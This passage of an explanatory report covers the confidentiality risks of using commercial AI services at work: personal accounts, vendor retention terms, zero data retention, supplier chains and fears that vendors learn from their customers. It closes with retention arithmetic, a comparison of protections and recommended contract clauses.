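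A ban on its own can reduce the leaks an employer detects without reducing the leaks themselves. An employee who can't open ChatGPT on a work computer can photograph the screen and use ChatGPT on a phone, which the employer's software doesn't monitor. An approved business account removes most of the reason to do that. The employer can then block personal logins on work devices and tell staff which material they may paste.

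### Broken promises to clients

Suppose a consultancy has promised to keep a client's documents only on named systems. An employee who pastes a document into a personal chatbot breaks that promise, even if nobody at the vendor opens the chat. The client may not be able to prove a financial loss, but it can end the contract.

A business account doesn't remove this risk, because the vendor is still another company holding the client's documents. Promises to clients about their documents helped keep some businesses away from Anthropic's newest models, which are subject to its 30-day retention rule. Willing also blames the GDPR, but the regulation allows a processor to store data for 30 days under a proper contract and for a good reason.

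The consultancy could also owe its client far more than it can recover from the vendor. If it pays $30 a month for each of 200 staff, its fees come to $72,000 a year. Under the 12-month liability limit described earlier, that is usually the most it could recover. If the client won $2 million, the consultancy would have to cover the remaining $1,928,000 itself or through insurance.

### Loss of trade secret protection

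Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, such as a manufacturing method or a pricing formula. Both US and EU law require the owner to take reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the right to it.

When an employee uses a personal account, the employer has no contract with the vendor, and the vendor's consumer terms may allow it to train on the text and let contractors read it. In the *Heppner* case, Judge Rakoff relied on similar terms to find that a defendant's chats with Claude were not confidential. That ruling concerned legal privilege, but a competitor accused of stealing a trade secret could also argue that information entered into a personal account was not confidential.

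One careless paste into an AI service would probably not destroy a trade secret, because the employee had no authority to disclose it and competitors still would not know it. A company that knew for years that its engineers were pasting source code into personal accounts, and did nothing, would have a harder time persuading a court that it had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

An organisation can reduce the risk to its secrets with a written policy, staff training and a business contract that requires confidentiality. It probably doesn't need zero data retention (ZDR) for this, since companies routinely store secrets on cloud services under confidentiality agreements.

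There is some evidence that shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, goes together with theft of intellectual property. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that in IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, attackers took intellectual property in 40% of breaches involving shadow AI, compared with 33% of all breaches. This doesn't show that the AI tools caused the loss, because companies that fail to notice them may also be worse at protecting their files.

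### A vendor that changes its terms

Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements learned in June 2026 that a vendor can withdraw a guarantee for its newest models. Anthropic later softened its 30-day rule, but customers could not have known in June that it would.

A customer needs enough notice to react. Anthropic's standard terms give 30 days. A company that needs 90 days to inform its clients, test another model and move its software would spend the last 60 days either breaking a promise or doing without the tool.

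An organisation can also lose access to a service for reasons that neither it nor the provider controls. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that a US government decision to block access to Fable 5 had led companies to consider using more than one vendor.

The best preparation is to sign a contract with a second vendor and test its model in advance. The company should also keep a set of test questions with known good answers, so that it can judge a replacement within days. A gateway, software that sits between a company's applications and several models, makes switching easier. If another company runs the gateway, that company also handles the confidential text and needs a contract too.

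### Suppliers behind an AI tool

A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with Anthropic covers requests from the customer's own account. If the customer's helpdesk software sends support tickets to the same model through the helpdesk company's account, the helpdesk company's terms apply. If that company never asked for ZDR, Anthropic might store the tickets for 30 days despite the customer's own agreement.

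According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), any software supplier can switch on a powerful new model overnight, before customers have assessed it. Forrester advises customers to find out which suppliers already use AI and to renegotiate older contracts that don't mention it.

The model behind a product may also have an unexpected origin. The US coding company Cursor built its latest model on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026). A company can download an open model and run it without contacting the model's developer, so this doesn't mean that Cursor sends its customers' code to Moonshot. But a customer with rules about Chinese software would want to know where the model came from, and might not think to ask an American supplier.

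Coding assistants have the longest chains of suppliers. According to Forrester, they depend on connectors that use the Model Context Protocol, extensions, configuration files and models, and inherit the developer's access to source code and cloud passwords. A faulty connector could therefore reach much more than the file the developer is working on. In IBM's study, compromised suppliers were the most common cause of AI security incidents. A company can limit the damage by running the assistant in a sealed environment with only the files it needs, and by approving connectors one at a time.

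### Could a vendor learn a customer's business and compete with it?

In July 2026 the heads of two large technology companies accused AI developers of exploiting their business customers. Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, told CNBC on 1 July that developers were "stealing" their customers' know-how while charging them for tools of little value. Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* (2026) reports that he mocked the promises developers make about data. He also warned that outside companies behind an AI service might not be bound by the same contract.

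Two weeks later Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made the argument more carefully in an essay. The economist Kenneth Arrow had observed that someone selling information often has to reveal it first, and the buyer then has no reason to pay. Nadella argued that AI puts the buyer in the seller's position, because a company must reveal its knowledge to get useful answers. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* quotes his description of knowledge leaking "trace by trace, correction by correction". He considered the corrections especially valuable, since an expert who fixes a model's mistake is explaining how the business works.

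Nadella wanted companies to keep their data, test questions and records of AI use inside a boundary that nothing crosses without consent. He went further in a television interview at the end of July, saying that a firm without this control "will not remain a firm" (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out*).

Both men's companies sell what they recommend. Microsoft rents out private cloud environments and software for switching between models, and earns money when companies run open models on its servers. It has also invested billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Palantir's main product lets companies use any model without exposing what Karp considers their competitive edge, and its shares rose about 9% on the day of his interview. Karp acknowledged that he profits from the practices he was criticising.

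In the same July interview, Nadella was also less strict about ordinary users, suggesting that people who get a free service might give up their data in exchange. Users of Microsoft's consumer Copilot do this unless they opt out of training.

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they don't train on business data unless the customer opts in. In a September statement quoted by Willing, Anthropic said it has "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". Neither Nolan nor Tom's Hardware reports a documented case of either company breaking this promise. Nadella's argument about corrections therefore applies best to personal accounts, to customers who have opted in, and to staff who press the feedback buttons.

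A vendor can still learn something about a customer's business without training on its text. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect data about how business customers use their services. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that OpenAI uses this data "to better understand how our services are used" and that Anthropic aggregates and anonymises it, but that details of what the data contains are hard to find. If a vendor noticed that law firms had tripled their use of its document tools, it could decide to build a product for law firms without reading their contracts. That would be ordinary market research, but a company that already sells software to law firms might still lose its business.

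AI developers compete with some of their customers. Palantir, for example, competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to supply the software through which large organisations use AI. There is no public evidence that developers take customers' secrets in order to compete, but a customer could not easily find such evidence because it can't inspect the vendor's training data.

The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported on 14 September that large companies worried about their data were demanding new guarantees from Anthropic or cutting back their use of its models. *輝達對Anthropic踩煞車* (黃, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia allows Claude for less sensitive work such as open-source software, but uses its own Nemotron models for tasks such as monitoring its supply chain. The defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton barred staff from using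 Anthropic's commercial model for its own cybersecurity work. Palantir pressed Anthropic for irrevocable zero data retention as a condition of offering Claude in Palantir's software.

These accounts rest on The Information's unnamed sources, and none of the companies immediately responded to Reuters (*Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports*, 2026). Nvidia and Palantir also have a joint product for companies that want to keep AI under their own control, and Karp was promoting it in his July interview. The restrictions show which work these companies consider too sensitive for an outside model, but they are not evidence that Anthropic misused anything.

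### How many records does a vendor hold?

A company might have 200 staff who each send 25 prompts a day, every day of the year. If each prompt and its response count as one record, the company creates 5,000 records a day. The table shows how many records the vendor would hold once the totals levelled off.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Records held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year retention, as on a personal Claude account with training allowed | 5,000 × 365 × 5 | 9,125,000 |
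| 30-day retention | 5,000 × 30 | 150,000 |
| ZDR, if the vendor flags one prompt in a thousand and keeps it for two years | 5 × 365 × 2 | 3,650 |

Moving staff from personal accounts to an arrangement with 30-day retention removes about 98% of the records. Then moving to zero data retention (ZDR) removes about 98% of the remainder. The first step is easier for most companies, and it removes far more records.

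The flagging rate is invented, because vendors don't publish theirs. The rate doesn't change the order of the rows, since a vendor can also keep flagged prompts for two years under the 30-day arrangement. At one flag per thousand prompts, that would add 3,500 older records to the 150,000.

If staff worked only 260 days a year, the five-year total would fall to 6.5 million and the ZDR total to 2,600. The assumed usage of about 150,000 prompts a month is also heavy compared with the 18,000 sent by Netskope's average organisation.

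At the rough rate of one sensitive prompt in 80, the vendor would hold about 114,000 sensitive records under five-year retention, 1,900 under 30-day retention and 46 under zero data retention (ZDR). The ZDR figure assumes that the vendor's software flags sensitive prompts as often as others, which may be wrong.

A court order can raise these totals. The 2025 preservation order stopped OpenAI's routine deletion for 136 days. At 5,000 records a day, that would have added 680,000 records to the 150,000 already held.

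The count leaves out several things:

- Uploaded files, which a vendor may keep until the customer deletes them, even under ZDR.
- Agents, which may send hundreds of requests to carry out one instruction.
- Copies on employees' computers and with the companies behind connectors.
- Feedback, which Anthropic keeps for five years.
- The size and value of each record. One prompt can contain a single question or an entire merger agreement.

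It also doesn't measure the chance that an outsider will obtain the records.

### Comparing the protections

The table compares five ways to use a model for confidential work. The entries for vendors' services are based on their terms as of November and December 2026, which earlier sections describe.

| Option | What the vendor still holds | Main cost | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
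| Business plan or standard API | Conversations, for 30 days on the API or the period the customer sets for chats | Subscription or usage fees | Little |
| ZDR | Flagged content, uploaded files and other data that features need | Getting approval and checking the settings of every project | Batch jobs and other features that need storage, if the customer wants full coverage |
| Customer-held storage | Little or no text, depending on how the vendor treats flagged content | Cloud storage and staff to read the alerts | Some features, such as new batch jobs with Anthropic |
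| Protected hardware | Little, if the approved software works as described | Finding a supplier and checking its proofs | Choice of models |
| Open model on the customer's own machines | Nothing | Servers and people to run them | The strongest models for some work |

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. These models address the worry about sharing text with a competing vendor more completely than the other options, because the developer never receives the text.

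Estimates of how much capability customers give up by using open models vary. Лазовский, in *Вы платите дважды*, cites the head of the software company Solo.io, who says open models offer about 90% of the capability of the leading ones for much less money. A single percentage obscures differences between tasks, since an open model might write an email just as well but fail at a long programming task. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, writes that companies may lose the best performance in coding and financial analysis. She adds that small desktop machines can run some open models but not the most advanced.

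If the company's 200 staff sent 5,000 prompts during an eight-hour day and the model took 20 seconds to answer each, it would be working on three or four answers at a time on average, which one suitable server can normally handle. The main costs are buying or renting a machine that is powerful enough for a good model but stands idle at night, and paying people who can maintain it.

Rob Gregory, head of information security at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that the choice meant "trading control for responsibility". The company has to install security updates, restrict access and decide how long to keep its own logs. It also loses the vendor's monitoring for stolen accounts. A badly protected server in an office may be easier to break into than a vendor's data centre.

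Using an open model doesn't by itself keep data inside an organisation. Vercel, which hosts web applications, found that 29% of the traffic through its AI gateway went to open models, a figure both Nolan and Лазовский repeat as evidence of a shift. Those requests still reach somebody's servers. A company that runs an open model on another company's computers has changed vendors and still needs the same contract.

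Few organisations need to handle all their prompts the same way. Nvidia's reported division is a sensible pattern, although few companies have a model of their own. The company in the example could use a business plan for ordinary work and ZDR for client documents. If one prompt in 20 contained its most valuable secrets, it would need its own server for only 250 prompts a day, which might justify a smaller machine. The main risk would be staff misjudging which prompts belong where, so the company should separate the work by project or team instead of asking people to decide each time.

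### Contract clauses to ask for

The table lists the clauses that close the gaps described in this and earlier sections.

| Clause | What to ask for | Why standard terms may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Written notice that is longer than the customer needs to inform its own clients and switch | Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice; OpenAI doesn't state how early it will warn of a withdrawal of ZDR |
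| Training ban | A ban that covers feedback, flagged conversations and de-identified copies, and limits what the vendor does with usage data | A general ban may leave all of these out |
| Deletion | A maximum period for each kind of data, including backups, and written confirmation | "At least 30 days" sets no upper limit |
| Sub-suppliers | A full list, notice of additions and a right to object, with the same duties for each one | Anthropic gives customers 15 days to object to a new subcontractor |
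| Audit | An independent test that deleted data is gone, and a record of staff access | A general security audit may not test deletion |
| Exit | A right to leave without penalty if the vendor withdraws a guarantee, with a refund, an export of data and time to move | The customer may otherwise have to pay for a service it can no longer use |

If a company has promised clients 30 days' warning before it uses a new subcontractor, it can't keep that promise when a vendor gives it only 15 days' notice. The company can negotiate a longer notice period with the vendor or promise its clients a shorter one.

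The same clauses belong in contracts with ordinary software suppliers that use AI. Forrester recommends requiring these suppliers to disclose which models they use, where the data goes and what happens to it when they use another company's model. A customer could also require the supplier to ask before using a new model on the customer's data.

Willing adds questions for vendors that offer ZDR, including whether the promise covers usage data and safety signals, who controls the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities could reach the servers. The answers are more useful in the contract, because a salesperson's description of how the service works today doesn't bind the vendor.

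Large buyers can negotiate these terms, though even Palantir had to press Anthropic for the guarantee it wanted. The clinic that spends $300 a month will normally have to accept the standard contract, but it can compare vendors' terms before choosing, pay monthly so it can leave, and keep its most sensitive letters out of the tool. It should also keep a dated copy of the terms it accepted, since the vendor may later replace the page.
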